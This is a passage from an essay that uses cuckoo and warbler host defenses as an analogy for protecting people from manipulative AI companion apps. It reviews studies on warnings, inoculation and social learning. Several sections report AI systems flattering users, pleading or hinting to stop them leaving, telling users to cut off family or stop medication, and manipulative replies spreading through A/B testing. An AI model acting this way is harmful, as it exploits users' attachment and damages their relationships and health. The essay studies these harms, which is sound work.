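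A parasite with many hosts, such as the cowbird, produces a different pattern. Suppose three host species share the same cowbirds, and rejecting cowbird eggs benefits the first species only above 10 cowbirds per square kilometer, the second only above 20, and the third only above 30. If the cowbird population settles at 20 per square kilometer, every bird of the first species should reject the eggs and every bird of the third should accept them. Only the second species should include both rejecters and accepters.

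Real hosts differ in roughly this way. Davies collected the results of experiments with eggs that looked unlike the host's own. Only 5 of 51 cowbird hosts rejected these eggs at intermediate rates, between 26 and 75 percent, compared with 17 of 58 cuckoo hosts. But evolutionary lag can also explain this difference. Cowbirds parasitize their hosts more heavily than cuckoos do, so once rejection appears in a cowbird host it should spread quickly, and biologists would find few species with intermediate rates.

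Takasu proposed a better test. If hosts are at equilibrium, those with the lowest break-even points should reject the most. If their defenses lag, there should be no such relationship, because useful mutations don't appear first in the species that need them most. By this test, the old cowbird hosts look close to equilibrium and the new ones seem to lag. However, Hosoi and Rothstein measured only the harm from parasitism, not the harm from rejection. Davies also concluded that both equilibrium and lag occur in nature.

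### Magpies that started rejecting within decades

The azure-winged magpie seems at first to be a host that quickly caught up with its parasite. Common cuckoos began to parasitize it in Japan about 40 years ago, according to *Host personality and seasonal parasitism risk do not account for egg rejection* (Jiang, Liang and Zhang, 2025). The magpies initially rarely defended themselves, but as parasitism increased, mobbing of cuckoos and egg rejection both rose sharply within a few decades.

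That is probably too fast for genetic change. Researchers cited by Jiang and colleagues suggest that the magpies already had the ability to reject eggs, perhaps from an encounter with a parasite long ago, and learned to use it when cuckoos arrived.

Evidence from magpies in China makes this more plausible. Jiang and colleagues put a quail egg in each of 31 nests in the country's northeast, at a site where nobody had found a parasitized nest for at least three years. The magpies rejected 28 of the eggs: 13 of 16 before the first cuckoo of the year arrived and 15 of 15 afterwards, a difference that could be due to chance. *Geographical Variation in Egg Rejection by Azure‐Winged Magpies (Cyanopica cyanus) Across China* also reports very high rejection in all three populations studied.

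This ability can fail when a parasite's eggs closely match the host's. The Asian koel is another parasite, and its eggs look to people very much like the magpies' own. In Wuhan, the magpies did not reject them.

### Defenses that outlast the parasite

Many birds still reject foreign eggs even though no parasite now lays in their nests. Medina and Langmore (2015), in *The costs of avian brood parasitism explain variation in egg rejection behaviour*, compared experiments on 198 species and found that species without a current parasite rejected foreign eggs as often as current hosts did. About half of the species without a parasite rejected every foreign egg, compared with less than a quarter of current hosts, according to Science News' *Cuckoos may have a long-lasting impact on other birds*.

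Medina and Langmore think that many of these species are former hosts whose parasites moved on because the hosts had become too good at rejecting. The red-backed shrike may be a recent example. It was once a common cuckoo host in Europe, but *Red-backed Shrikes (Lanius collurio) resist acoustic mimicry by the Common Cuckoo* reports that cuckoos now parasitize fewer than 1 percent of its nests in most populations, probably because the shrikes got better at recognizing and rejecting cuckoo eggs.

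We can't tell from the comparison how many species lost the defense after their parasite left, because those species would be easy to parasitize again and would count as current hosts once a cuckoo returned. Still, it's good evidence that rejection can persist for many generations without being needed.

Hosts appear to evolve defenses in proportion to the harm those defenses prevent. Rejection was more likely to evolve where the parasite was large relative to its host, and where its chick cleared the nest of the host's young. Science News reports that species at higher latitudes reject more, perhaps because a short breeding season leaves little time to nest again.

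### The decline at Wicken Fen

The defenses of reed warblers at Wicken Fen weakened over time. Thorogood and Davies report that cuckoos parasitized 24 percent of the warblers' nests in 1985 and 1 percent in 2012. The number of warblers stayed about the same, so parasitism fell because there were fewer cuckoos. Cuckoos were declining across England, possibly because they had fewer caterpillars to eat or because conditions had worsened in Africa or along their migration route.

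The researchers tested the warblers with resin model eggs the size and weight of a cuckoo's. Some were plain blue or pale gray with brown spots, quite unlike a warbler's egg, and others closely matched one. The researchers counted an egg as rejected if it disappeared or the warblers deserted the nest, and as accepted if the birds were still incubating it six days after completing their clutch.

| Year | Nests parasitized | Unlike eggs rejected | Matching eggs rejected |
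|---|---|---|---|
| 1985–86 | 24% (in 1985) | 31 of 42 (74%) | 1 of 25 (4%) |
| 1997 | 2–6% (1995–97) | 32 of 126 (25%) | 6 of 39 (15%) |
| 2012 | 1% | 11 of 59 (19%) | 3 of 26 (12%) |

The paper's abstract reports that rejection fell from 61 to 11 percent, which doesn't match these counts. Either way, the fall was large, and nearly all of it had happened by 1997. The small drop after that could be due to chance.

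Mobbing declined too. In the 1980s at least 90 percent of pairs mobbed a stuffed cuckoo at the nest, but by the end of the study only 38 percent mobbed a model.

The warblers had not become less aggressive in general. They mobbed a stuffed jay, a predator of eggs and chicks, at 6 of 12 nests in the late 1980s and 5 of 13 in 2002, and their response to a sparrowhawk hardly changed. If they had started deserting fewer nests for some unrelated reason, they should also have rejected matching eggs less often, but they did not. Throwing out an egg did not seem to have become harder, since the warblers damaged or removed some of their own eggs about as often as before.

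### Too fast for genes

A rough calculation shows why natural selection can't explain the change. The ratio of rejecters to accepters fell from about 2.8 to 1 (31 to 11) in 1985–86 to about 0.34 to 1 in 1997, or 12 percent of its earlier value. Davies estimates that a rejecting pair in an unparasitized nest loses about 10 percent of its eggs by mistake. Suppose that cuckoos vanished in 1985, that rejecters then left 10 percent fewer young than accepters, and that every chick inherited its parents' behavior. The ratio would then fall by 10 percent each generation and take about 20 generations to drop that far. Only about a dozen breeding seasons had passed, and the warblers still had some cuckoos to reject, which would have slowed the change further.

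Thorogood and Davies also found differences of similar size within a single year. Warblers defended themselves more if cuckoos were parasitizing many nests when the warblers laid, and they rejected fewer eggs later in the season, when fewer cuckoos were present. In the 1980s, warblers rejected more matching eggs after seeing a cuckoo, so individual birds can clearly change their behavior. Reed warblers elsewhere in Europe showed the same relationship between rejection and the local rate of parasitism. The most likely explanation is that warblers throughout the range can raise or lower their defenses.

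Researchers did not follow the same birds through the decline, and reed warblers don't live long, so most birds in 2012 had probably never met many cuckoos. When the analysis of egg rejection used only data from 1985 and 1986, the link with local parasitism was in the same direction but could have been due to chance. These gaps don't restore the case for a genetic explanation, but they leave it unclear how much of the decline came from experienced birds becoming less wary and how much from young birds that never learned to be wary.

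Flexible defenses suit the reed warbler, which nests in scattered patches of reed where the risk of parasitism may differ from year to year and between sites a few miles apart. Such defenses also depend on a good cue to the risk. A host of the common cuckoo can judge its risk by how many cuckoos it sees, but cowbirds use so many hosts that seeing one is a weaker sign of danger to any particular species.

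Some defenses can't recover as quickly as behavior can. Without parasites, the markings that distinguish one female's eggs from another's can fade within a few decades. A bird whose eggs look like its neighbor's will then struggle to spot a foreign one, however alert it is.

### How fast people and companies change

Humans evolve too slowly for genetic defenses to keep pace with AI systems that exploit social attachment. A human generation lasts more than 25 years, and ChatGPT came out in 2022. People therefore have to learn or build their defenses.

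Learning can be quick. American robins became stricter about which eggs they accepted after a day with an obviously foreign egg in the nest. Users may need only a few weeks to notice that an AI companion always has one more thing to tell them as they leave, although nobody seems to have tested this.

Some of what looks like slow learning may be closer to equilibrium. Hinting at one more thing kept people talking to Jessie only briefly, so a user who enjoys the app may sensibly decide not to guard against it. A simpler way to leave might change that user's behavior, but waiting won't.

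Companies can change their AI systems faster than users can adapt. A company can test two versions of a reply on different groups, measure which one keeps users longer, and give it to everyone within days. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users so much that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI said small tests before the release had looked good because users seemed to like the new version. It also thought that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had contributed. The episode shows that a company can quickly introduce a harmful trait and then remove it when enough people complain.

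Users who learn may also push companies toward subtler tactics. In a model by Xu and colleagues, hosts that learned more from experience evolved stricter acceptance thresholds, but parasites evolved eggs that matched better. Similarly, if users learn to ignore open pleas to stay, a company that measures only how long people stay will find that less obvious tactics work better. Users would still gain from getting rid of the pleas, but they couldn't assume that the pressure had stopped.

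### Whether it matters that companies design on purpose

One objection to the comparison is that AI companions don't evolve. Cuckoo eggs change because some females leave more descendants than others, whereas engineers can foresee how users will react to a companion's plea and rewrite it before anyone has resisted it. Engineers can also copy an AI model exactly, without the random errors that supply variation for natural selection. If companies plan every change, a theory based on cuckoos and warblers can't predict what the companies will do next.

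Companies can plan ahead, but they have probably planned less of a companion's behavior than the objection implies, since the tactics that companion apps used most were not the ones that held people longest.

When a company tests two replies and keeps the one that holds users longer, that is also a form of selection. Nobody has to know why the reply works or intend to manipulate anyone. Training on users' ratings is similar. Competition between companies can have the same effect, since an app that keeps its subscribers is more likely to survive. So we should expect some manipulative behavior to spread through products without anyone choosing it, as a begging call spreads among cuckoos.

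Selection by a company may not follow the same rules as selection in birds. *Persona Parasitology*, for example, bases its predictions on the assumption that AI personas gradually separate into strains according to how they spread. A system that tries several approaches in one conversation and keeps whatever works could combine the strains' methods and change much faster. The comparison with birds is therefore more useful for suggesting which pressures exist than for predicting how quickly AI systems will change.

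Planning also gives companies a choice that cuckoos lack. A cuckoo chick can't decide to beg less for the warblers' sake, but a company can reject a version that keeps users longer by making them feel guilty. It can also compare versions on other measures, such as whether users say a week later that their time was well spent. If the company won't do this, a government can require it to, so deliberate design is a reason for more hope as well as more concern.

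### Warnings about persuasion

Warnings are the quickest way to prepare people, and the best recent evidence on them comes from politics. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans in total. In one, people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the other, they discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The researchers instructed the chatbot to change each person's mind, usually by arguing against their initial view.

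Before the conversation, some participants read a short warning that chatbots can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, and that someone can instruct them to persuade or manipulate. Without the warning, people's views moved an average of 8.4 points toward the chatbot's side on a 100-point scale. The warning reduced this movement by about 48 percent. The researchers also averaged the reduction in points, which weights the topics differently, and found a drop of about 2 points, so the warning did help, but by less than the percentage may suggest.

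Two other results are encouraging. In the second experiment, some people also learned which side the chatbot would argue for, but this protected them no better than the general warning alone. A general warning may therefore stay useful when a company changes its tactics. The warning also had no detectable effect on people's overall trust in AI, so it doesn't seem to have worked by making them generally suspicious.

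Orchinik and Rand's warning, unlike the reminders some US states want, told people that the machine might be trying to change their minds. This difference could explain why the warning worked, even though other studies have found that labeling messages as AI-generated doesn't reliably reduce their influence.

It's less clear that such a warning would protect someone attached to a companion. A person who learns that an argument is one-sided can discount it, but a plea not to leave isn't an argument. People also noticed that the hint at one more thing was manipulative but did not mind it, so a warning could help people recognize manipulation without making them reject it. To find out, researchers would have to test the warning on people who have used a companion for months and count how many leave when they say they will.

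### Training people to resist

Training people takes longer than warning them but may teach them more. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026), people played the part of a language model in training. They predicted the next word, imitated sample answers and then chose between two responses to earn a reward. They saw how a model can learn to use emotional appeals and tailor messages to a person. A comparison group watched a video about the history of AI.

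Everyone then talked to a chatbot that asked for a charity donation, asked for money without giving a good reason, or recommended hotels while featuring some more prominently. Across the three situations, the odds of persuasion were 42 percent lower among people who had played the game. This is a reduction in odds rather than in the number of people persuaded, so if half of an untrained group gave in, about 37 percent of a trained group would.

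The study had only 274 participants, so the true reduction could be anywhere from very small to about 65 percent. Among the people who did pay, those with training gave less to the chatbot that was only after money ($43 on average, against $61) and more to the charity ($72, against $63). Good training should produce this difference, since a person who refuses everyone also refuses people who deserve help. But the groups of people who paid were very small, so the pattern needs to be replicated.

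The request for money without a good reason in Fan's trial is closer to romance fraud than to an AI companion's plea for company. It also came within minutes of participants meeting the chatbot, so the trial doesn't show whether the training would still help after a fraudster had spent three months being kind.

Psychologists call a related approach inoculation. In 1961, William McGuire proposed that exposure to weak versions of an argument could help people resist stronger ones, much as a vaccine prepares the body for a disease. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) applies the idea to AI and argues that people need to experience AI's failures, not just read about them. It cites a review of earlier trials in which the protection extended to arguments the training had not covered, and a field experiment that showed 90-second videos about manipulation techniques to about 5.4 million YouTube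 users.

An inoculation for companion apps could let people practice saying goodbye to a chatbot that tries every tactic in the audit. They would learn to recognize a plea or a hint and, more usefully, rehearse closing the app anyway. The idea is plausible, but the evidence for inoculation comes mainly from studies of arguments and misinformation, and no trial seems to have tested it against a companion that someone loves.

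### How long the protection lasts

Orchinik and Rand measured people's views right after the conversation, and Fan and colleagues ran their whole trial in one session, so neither trial shows whether the protection would last a week.

In 2025, Rakoen Maertens and colleagues reported five experiments, with more than 11,000 people, on teaching resistance to misinformation. Text and video lessons could still help after a month, while the effect of a game faded sooner. Reminders that refreshed people's memory of the lesson made the protection last longer. If resistance to AI companions fades at a similar rate, a single lesson at school won't protect a teenager through a year-long relationship with one.

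Companies could also repeatedly show users a short warning, but people might stop reading it. It might be better to show the warning when the risk changes, such as after an update that gives an AI companion new ways to request attention.

Vigilance might then fade for the same reason it faded at Wicken Fen. If manipulative replies became rare, users would have less reason to watch for them. Relaxing would be sensible as long as such replies really were rare. The warblers saved effort by relaxing, and lost little because hardly any cuckoos were left.

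Users' defenses would weaken if manipulation became harder to see without becoming less common. Warblers judge their risk partly by the cuckoos they see, so cuckoos benefit from staying hidden. Users who judge their risk by open pleas would similarly relax after a company dropped those pleas, even if it had replaced them with more effective hints. Published audits of what AI companions write to departing users would be a more reliable guide than each user's own impression.

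A company could also bring manipulation back after several years without it, when many users had never experienced it. Thorogood and Davies expect that the warblers could recover their defenses fairly quickly if cuckoos returned, because some birds would still have experience of them and others could learn from their neighbors. People also have written records, but a 14-year-old using an AI companion for the first time is unlikely to look up what a different app did in 2025.

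Blackbirds and azure-winged magpies still throw out odd eggs where cuckoos hardly ever lay, probably because doing so burdens them very little. This suggests that people could keep up similarly easy defenses for years, such as closing an app without waiting for its reply to a goodbye, or calling a relative's usual number before sending money. Judging the motive behind every message takes much more effort, and most people would probably stop after a few uneventful months.

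## Warnings from neighbors and defense in groups

A reed warbler can learn to defend itself against cuckoos by watching its neighbors, without first losing a brood. People can also learn about AI companions from the experience of others. This matters most for people who have no experience of their own, such as a teenager trying a companion for the first time.

### What mobbing achieves

Reed warblers that mob a cuckoo fly close to it, give harsh rasping calls and snap their bills. Some hosts also strike it. *Fatal mobbing and attack of the common cuckoo by its warbler hosts* (Zhao, Luo and colleagues, 2022) describes several Oriental reed warblers pecking a female cuckoo to death. Such killings must be rare, but even a small risk of injury gives a cuckoo a reason to try another nest.

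At Wicken Fen, the benefit of mobbing depends on where the nest is. Cuckoos hide in trees and bushes to watch the warblers, so nests near this cover are at high risk. *Combining personal with social information facilitates host defences* (Thorogood and Davies, 2016) reports that at those sites, cuckoos parasitize mobbing pairs only about a quarter as often as pairs that don't mob. But where parasitism was uncommon, mobbing seemed to attract cuckoos, according to Scientific American.

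Mobbing can injure a warbler or expose it to predators, and the bird it attacks may be a sparrowhawk rather than a cuckoo. *Strategic variation in mobbing as a front line of defense* (Welbergen and Davies, 2009) reports that warblers adjusted their mobbing to the local risk of parasitism.

### Learning from the neighbors

In *Social transmission of a host defense against cuckoo parasitism*, Davies and Welbergen (2009) let reed warblers watch their neighbors mob either a cuckoo or a harmless parrot. Warblers that had watched neighbors mob a cuckoo then mobbed cuckoos more at their own nests, but didn't mob parrots more. Warblers that had watched neighbors mob a parrot didn't change their response to either bird.

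So warblers seem to be born ready to learn about some kinds of intruder and not others, and they don't simply copy any attack they see. *Social learning and culture in birds* (Aplin, Crates and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example, in which blackbirds learned more easily from each other to fear an unfamiliar bird than to fear a plastic bottle.

Superb fairy-wrens also have to learn to recognize cuckoos. Langmore, Feeney and colleagues (2012), in *Learned recognition of brood parasitic cuckoos in the superb fairy-wren Malurus cyaneus*, showed a freeze-dried bronze-cuckoo to fairy-wrens at four sites around Canberra, all within a few kilometers of each other. The birds mobbed it intensely at the two sites where cuckoos often laid, but reacted to it about as they did to a harmless honeyeater at the two where cuckoos rarely laid. The sites were probably too close together for the birds to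 differ genetically. Birds that had met cuckoos before mobbed the specimen even where no cuckoos were around.

Birds can retain what they learn this way. After people in distinctive masks captured some American crows, other crows and their young learned to mob anyone wearing the masks. Aplin and colleagues report that the mobbing continued for at least five years.

### Why warblers need two kinds of evidence

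In the 1980s, warblers at Wicken Fen rejected more eggs after seeing a cuckoo at the nest. Later, when cuckoos were scarce, seeing one no longer had this effect. Thorogood and Davies suspected that the later birds lacked a second cue, their neighbors' alarm.

For each of 82 pairs, the researchers put a painted wooden cuckoo, or a wooden parrot for comparison, on the rim of the nest. At least two hours before or after, they put a cuckoo or parrot on a neighboring territory and played recordings of mobbing calls, which drew the pair over to look. Some pairs saw a cuckoo in both places, some only at home, some only next door and some in neither. Immediately after showing a pair the model at its own nest, the researchers drew 40 brown spots on one of the four eggs there. They returned three days later.

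Fourteen pairs had rejected an egg, and three of them had thrown out one of their own unmarked eggs. Pairs that had seen a cuckoo both at home and next door were more likely to reject an egg, but neither sighting alone made a detectable difference.

Seeing two cuckoos might simply have alarmed the warblers more than seeing one. In a second experiment with 32 pairs, some saw a cuckoo twice at their own nest, while others saw one at home and one next door. The recorded calls drew every pair next door, but pairs that found a cuckoo there still rejected more eggs than pairs that found a parrot. Only 22 pairs rejected eggs across both experiments, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the second experiment makes other explanations much less plausible.

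The warblers' behavior makes sense if neither cue is reliable. A gray, barred bird at the nest might be a hawk, or a cuckoo that inspects the nest but doesn't lay. A cuckoo seen at a neighbor's nest may never visit theirs.

Suppose that cuckoos parasitize 5 percent of nests, about the rate during the experiment, and that each cue is four times as likely if a cuckoo has laid in the nest. The odds that a nest is parasitized start at 1 to 19. One cue raises them to 4 to 19, a 17 percent chance, and both cues raise them to 16 to 19, or 46 percent. Davies put the break-even rate for rejecting a well-matched egg between 19 and 41 percent, so a warbler should keep the egg after one cue and reject it after two. The factor of four is invented, but the example shows how two weak cues can justify an action that neither justifies alone.

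Combining cues only works if they are independent. If two friends warn a user about AI companions after reading the same article, the second warning adds little to the first. But if the user has noticed that the companion pleads at every goodbye, and his sister has noticed that he keeps canceling dinner, they have separate pieces of evidence.

### Helpers at the nest

About 9 percent of bird species breed cooperatively, with at least three adults caring for the young. Feeney, Medina and colleagues (2013) found in *Brood parasitism and the evolution of cooperative breeding in birds* that cooperative breeders and brood parasites tend to live in the same parts of the world, and that helpers strengthen a nest's defenses.

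In the field, larger groups of superb fairy-wrens were more vigilant around the nest, attacked model cuckoos more aggressively, and were parasitized less, according to The Conversation's *How birds cooperate to defeat cuckoos*. Larger groups may also hold better territories, so the helpers may not explain all of the difference in parasitism.

A cuckoo that gets past a large group's defenses grows faster and is less likely to be eaten than one in a small group's nest, because the group's helpers also look after it. A person's family can also end up supporting an AI companion. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) describes one user whose human partner and AI companion both take part in some of the couple's intimate moments. That may suit everyone involved, but it leaves one fewer person likely to object if the companion starts doing harm.

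### An alarm that other species understand

Superb fairy-wrens have a special "whining" call for cuckoos. *Learned use of an innate sound-meaning association in birds* (Feeney, Kennerley and colleagues, 2025) found that 21 host species make similar calls at their own brood parasites, although these species last shared an ancestor about 53 million years ago.

The researchers showed models of a cuckoo, several predators and a harmless bird to fairy-wrens and another Australian host, the white-browed scrubwren. Both species whined mainly at the cuckoo. At scrubwren nests, an average of almost 10 birds of other species came within five meters of the cuckoo model, compared with about one or fewer for the other models.

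Next, the researchers played whining calls at nests in Australia and China. Hosts in each country came to calls from the other about as readily as to their own species' calls, even though they could never have heard the foreign calls before. Responding to the call seems to be innate, although earlier research had shown that fairy-wrens have to learn from experienced birds when to make it.

Whining was more common among species that live where many hosts and parasites interact, but cooperative breeders were no more likely to whine than other birds. The call therefore seems to matter more for defense shared between species than for defense within a family. But great reed warblers have no distinct call for cuckoos, and yellow warblers respond to cowbirds with a call other than the whine, which sends them back to sit tightly on the nest.

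People have no alarm for manipulative software that strangers understand without learning it, so their warnings have to explain what the danger is.

### When alarms fail

Female common cuckoos come in two colors, gray and a reddish brown called rufous. In an experiment described by the University of Cambridge, reed warblers that had watched their neighbors mob one color became more likely to mob that color but not the other. When the warblers in an area are alert to gray cuckoos, a rufous one has a better chance of laying unnoticed.

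People warned about one app's pleas to stay could still be swayed by another product's hints, so a warning about anything that makes leaving harder may protect them better.

Alarms can also help the parasite. Marton, Fülöp and colleagues (2019), in *Host alarm calls attract the unwanted attention*, played great reed warbler alarm calls through a loudspeaker. Female cuckoos approached in 5 of 16 trials, and in none of 16 trials with dove calls. Only 1 of 16 nests was visible in drone footage, so the calls may help cuckoos find them.

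Warblers that called at the researchers during nest visits also suffered more parasitism. Marton and colleagues acknowledge that the causation could be reversed, since an earlier cuckoo visit may have made those warblers more alert.

A defense against parasites can also expose a nest to predators. Campobello and Sealy (2018), in *Evolutionary significance of antiparasite, antipredator and learning phenotypes of avian nest defence*, measured how much reed warblers stepped up their defenses after a simulated attack. Warblers that learned to call more were parasitized less often. But those that learned to move around more, which can distract an intruder, lost more nests to predation, perhaps because the movement attracted predators. Learning protected the warblers from cuckoos but had no clear effect on how many eggs hatched, so the study doesn't show that it left them better off.

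### What friends and family notice

Friends may notice what a user has stopped doing before they know anything about the AI companion. For *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI as young adults. One had given up video games and calls with friends to spend her nights texting her companion. Another went from chatting two hours a day to chatting from morning until she fell asleep.

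Other people may also notice a change that the user can't see. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 185 reports sent to a support group, the Human Line Project. Users wrote 95 about themselves, and relatives, partners, friends and others wrote the remaining 90 about someone else.

About 84 percent of the reports by other people mentioned isolation, compared with 31 percent of the users' own. The form for relatives and friends asked directly whether the person had withdrawn from relationships, which probably explains some of the gap. That form didn't ask directly about loss of insight, meaning that the person no longer recognized that something was wrong, but 60 percent of the reports by others mentioned it, compared with 22 percent of the users' own.

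The two sets of reports describe different cases, and relatives may write mainly about the worst ones. Nobody verified the reports. But people who have lost insight are probably not good at reporting that loss, so the difference is probably partly real.

### Why private chats hinder warnings

When warblers catch a female cuckoo at their nest, their calls bring the neighbors over, and those neighbors are then more likely to reject her egg if she lays in their nests too. Thorogood and Davies argue that this is why cuckoos are so secretive and lay so fast.

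A companion app gets the same benefit without having to hide, because a user typing to an AI looks to anyone else in the room like someone texting a friend. According to *If I Can See You* (2026), other people learn about a text or voice companion mainly when they overhear it or when the user shows or tells them.

Many users prefer not to tell others about their AI relationships. One participant in *Large Language Lovers* told their adult children about using AI for business but not about the romance. Some users also have good reasons for wanting privacy. A man in Chen and Hiniker's study had confided in his girlfriend, who told a friend, and soon his whole circle knew, a problem his AI companion had never caused him.

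Secrecy isn't a reliable sign of dependence. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, found no significant link between dependence and hiding chatbot use from family, friends or therapists. Both dependent and non-dependent participants typically gave the lowest answer on the scale. A parent who watches only for secrecy could therefore miss dependence in a child who uses a chatbot openly.

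A chatbot can also weaken the relationships that warnings would come through. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) reports that after a month of routine conversations with a chatbot, people's preferences for emotional support had shifted from humans toward AI. These were stated preferences, and the people may not have dropped any friends.

A cuckoo can avoid a warbler's neighbors, but it can't persuade the warbler to stop listening to them. In the worst cases, a chatbot turns the user against other people. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) collects cases from the press, including one in which a chatbot told a man to cut all his social ties and another in which a chatbot encouraged someone with bipolar disorder to cut off the people who were helping.

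### Why ridicule may drive users into hiding

People who hide an AI companion often do so because they expect contempt. Users interviewed for *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026) hid their relationships from friends and family so that nobody would call them "delusional." One of Chen and Hiniker's participants had watched videos mocking people like her and read comments saying they used AI because no one loved them. The mockery made her feel ashamed and begin to doubt what she was doing, but she was using the companion because she already worried about boring her friends and family with her problems.

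The clearest example is a 20-year-old man whose artist friends strongly opposed AI. He kept using it but told them he didn't, and he hated lying to them. Shame once made him stop, but he felt lonely without his AI companion and went back to it. His friends' disapproval gave him a reason to stop, but it also made it harder to ask them for company.

*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) found that expressions of loneliness increased more among companion users than in a comparison group, and suggests that stigma can make users reach out less. People may also take up a companion because they are becoming lonelier, so the companion and the stigma may not explain all of the increase.

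Mobbing is a poor model for how a friend should behave. The warblers attack the cuckoo, but ridicule hurts the user rather than the AI system. A friend who says "we've missed you on Fridays" makes the same observation as one who jokes about robot girlfriends, but gives the user less reason to lie in reply.

### Whether other people reduce dependence

There is little direct evidence that friends and family reduce dependence. None of these studies randomly assigned users to hear a warning from someone they know, so their evidence is mostly individual stories.

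The stories suggest that spending time with other people helps users leave AI companions more than criticism does. One woman in Chen and Hiniker's study started a relationship with a chatbot after a breakup, then spent more time with her friends and deleted the app about two months later. She was also getting over the breakup, which may have been enough by itself to make her stop. Another participant returned to his AI companions after about a year away and said he would need them less if he had a busier social life or a partner. Of the seven participants who had broken up with an AI companion, five went back.

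Direct requests to stop can fail even within a marriage. A participant in *Large Language Lovers* whose husband asked them to stop replied that the companion was very important to them and that they loved him. A participant in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* reported that family and friends complained about their chatbot use, but this does not show that the warnings worked.

People trying to quit chatbots don't often mention new relationships. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) examined Reddit posts by people who described themselves as addicted to chatbots. Of 79 entries that rated a way of recovering, only 7 were about making real connections. Seven entries are too few to show how well this approach works, and people who recovered by spending more time with friends may have had less reason to post.

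Friends may help someone leave an AI companion, and leaving may then give that person more time for friends. In the trial where people gave up AI assistants for two weeks, they met others in person more often. But someone who has no friends to start with can't rely on either effect.

### User communities

Other users are most likely to know what an AI companion does, and a user can ask them without telling anyone at home. In about 11 percent of the posts in *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025), users asked for advice on quitting Character.AI. Members of the forums in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) warned each other not to let a chatbot replace professional care. Others objected that simply telling people with anxiety not to struggle doesn't help, especially if they have nobody else to turn to.

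Forums can also give users some of the human company they lack. *The AI Amplifier Effect* describes women on the Chinese platform RedNote who met because they were all dating AIs and became friends. They heard opinions from outside their AI chats, although only from other people who were dating AIs.

But many communities exist to enjoy AI companions, and their members defend the companions. In *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), which analyzed posts from a Reddit community, one member compared choosing an AI over a human partner to choosing filet mignon over an old gas station hot dog. Users can also organize to protect a companion, as they did in the campaign to keep GPT-4o. About 2 percent of the Reddit posts described damage to relationships with family and friends, and a similar share expressed concern about emotional manipulation by companies. A community can therefore defend its members' companions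 while distrusting the companies that run them.

A warbler's neighbors gain from driving a cuckoo away because it may target their nests next, and their alarm is a by-product of that defense. People in a forum for AI companion users have divided loyalties, since they may lose something they love if a warning succeeds. People in a forum for quitting have mostly had bad experiences and may be too quick to see harm. What a newcomer hears therefore depends largely on which forum they find first.

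Enthusiasm for AI companions also spreads between people. Several of Chen and Hiniker's participants tried one after seeing someone else's chats on TikTok or YouTube. Reed warblers did not learn to mob a parrot by watching their neighbors do it, but people can learn from each other to seek out a companion as easily as to avoid one.

### Schools, clinicians and incident reports

Classmates often know about relationships that adults don't. In a 2025 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, cited by Chen and Hiniker, about a fifth of high school students had been in a romance with an AI or knew someone who had. A teacher might notice only late homework. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants said his companion had kept him from his schoolwork, but two others had turned to theirs because they were afraid of exams. A school that treats companion use as a discipline problem could miss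 why the student wanted the companion.

Clinicians can ask patients about chatbot use as routinely as they ask about sleep or alcohol, and patients may find it easier to answer a question than to raise the subject. About a third of the reports that Morrin and colleagues analyzed mentioned an earlier mental illness, so some of the people described may already have had a clinician who could ask. Regular appointments would also let a clinician notice changes that a single conversation would not reveal. Researchers still need to test whether these questions reduce harm.

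Journalists can spread a warning beyond one family. In one case in *Lost in Delusion*, a relative described a woman who had stopped taking her schizophrenia medication after a chatbot told her she didn't have the illness. Another family could learn to recognize the danger from that account without experiencing it themselves. But reporters tend to pick dramatic cases, so readers may learn to look for a psychotic crisis and overlook a teenager who has slowly stopped seeing friends.

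Incident reports can reveal a pattern that no single family could see. Among the reports with a date, harm most often began between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues note that in April an update made GPT-4o flatter users too much and ChatGPT began remembering earlier chats, but they acknowledge that more people were also using chatbots by then. The support group's form recorded the product but not the model version, and fewer than half of the reports gave a usable date. Recording the date and model version for every case, along with how many people were using each version, would make it much easier to separate the effect of a harmful update from that of a growing number of users.

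## Rules for the companies that supply AI companions

People can learn about an AI companion's bad behavior from friends, clinicians and incident reports, but only the company that makes the companion can remove that behavior. Putting pressure on the company is more like punishing a partner that sometimes cheats in a partnership that benefits both sides. Cuckoos and warblers are a poor model for this, because a warbler gets nothing it wants from a cuckoo and can't make it behave better.

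### Client fish and their cleaners

The bluestreak cleaner wrasse is a small reef fish that eats parasites off larger fish, which biologists call its clients. A cleaner may have up to 2,000 encounters with clients a day. Both sides usually gain, but cleaners would rather eat the client's protective mucus than its parasites, and sometimes bite the client to get it. Clients may then chase the cleaner or stop visiting it, which the philosopher Rachael Brown and the evolutionary biologist Robert Brooks call policing in an article on ScienceAlert.

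The biologists Redouan Bshary and Alexandra Grutter showed in 2005 that punishment changes how cleaner fish feed. They offered cleaners two foods on a plastic plate and pulled the plate away or chased the fish with it whenever a cleaner ate the food it preferred. The cleaners learned to eat the food they liked less. In 2006, Bshary and Grutter reported that clients spent more time near cleaners they had seen cooperating with another fish, so a cleaner that bites one client can lose others that were watching.

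Brown and Brooks applied this idea to smartphones in 2025. They argue that phones began as useful partners, but that some apps now serve companies and advertisers better than they serve users. According to ANU's *Smartphones* (2025), Brown thinks that restoring the balance requires being able to detect exploitation and respond to it. Both are hard for phone users, because much of the exploitation is hidden and people who rely on a phone for memory and navigation can't easily stop using it. Brown suggests that legal limits on what the "parasites" can do might work best.

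In ANU Reporter, Brown says phones have done a lot for people with disabilities or diabetes. She does not want people to throw their phones away, but recommends asking who benefits from each use. That question is harder to answer for someone with an AI companion, who may feel better during every conversation while losing touch with friends.

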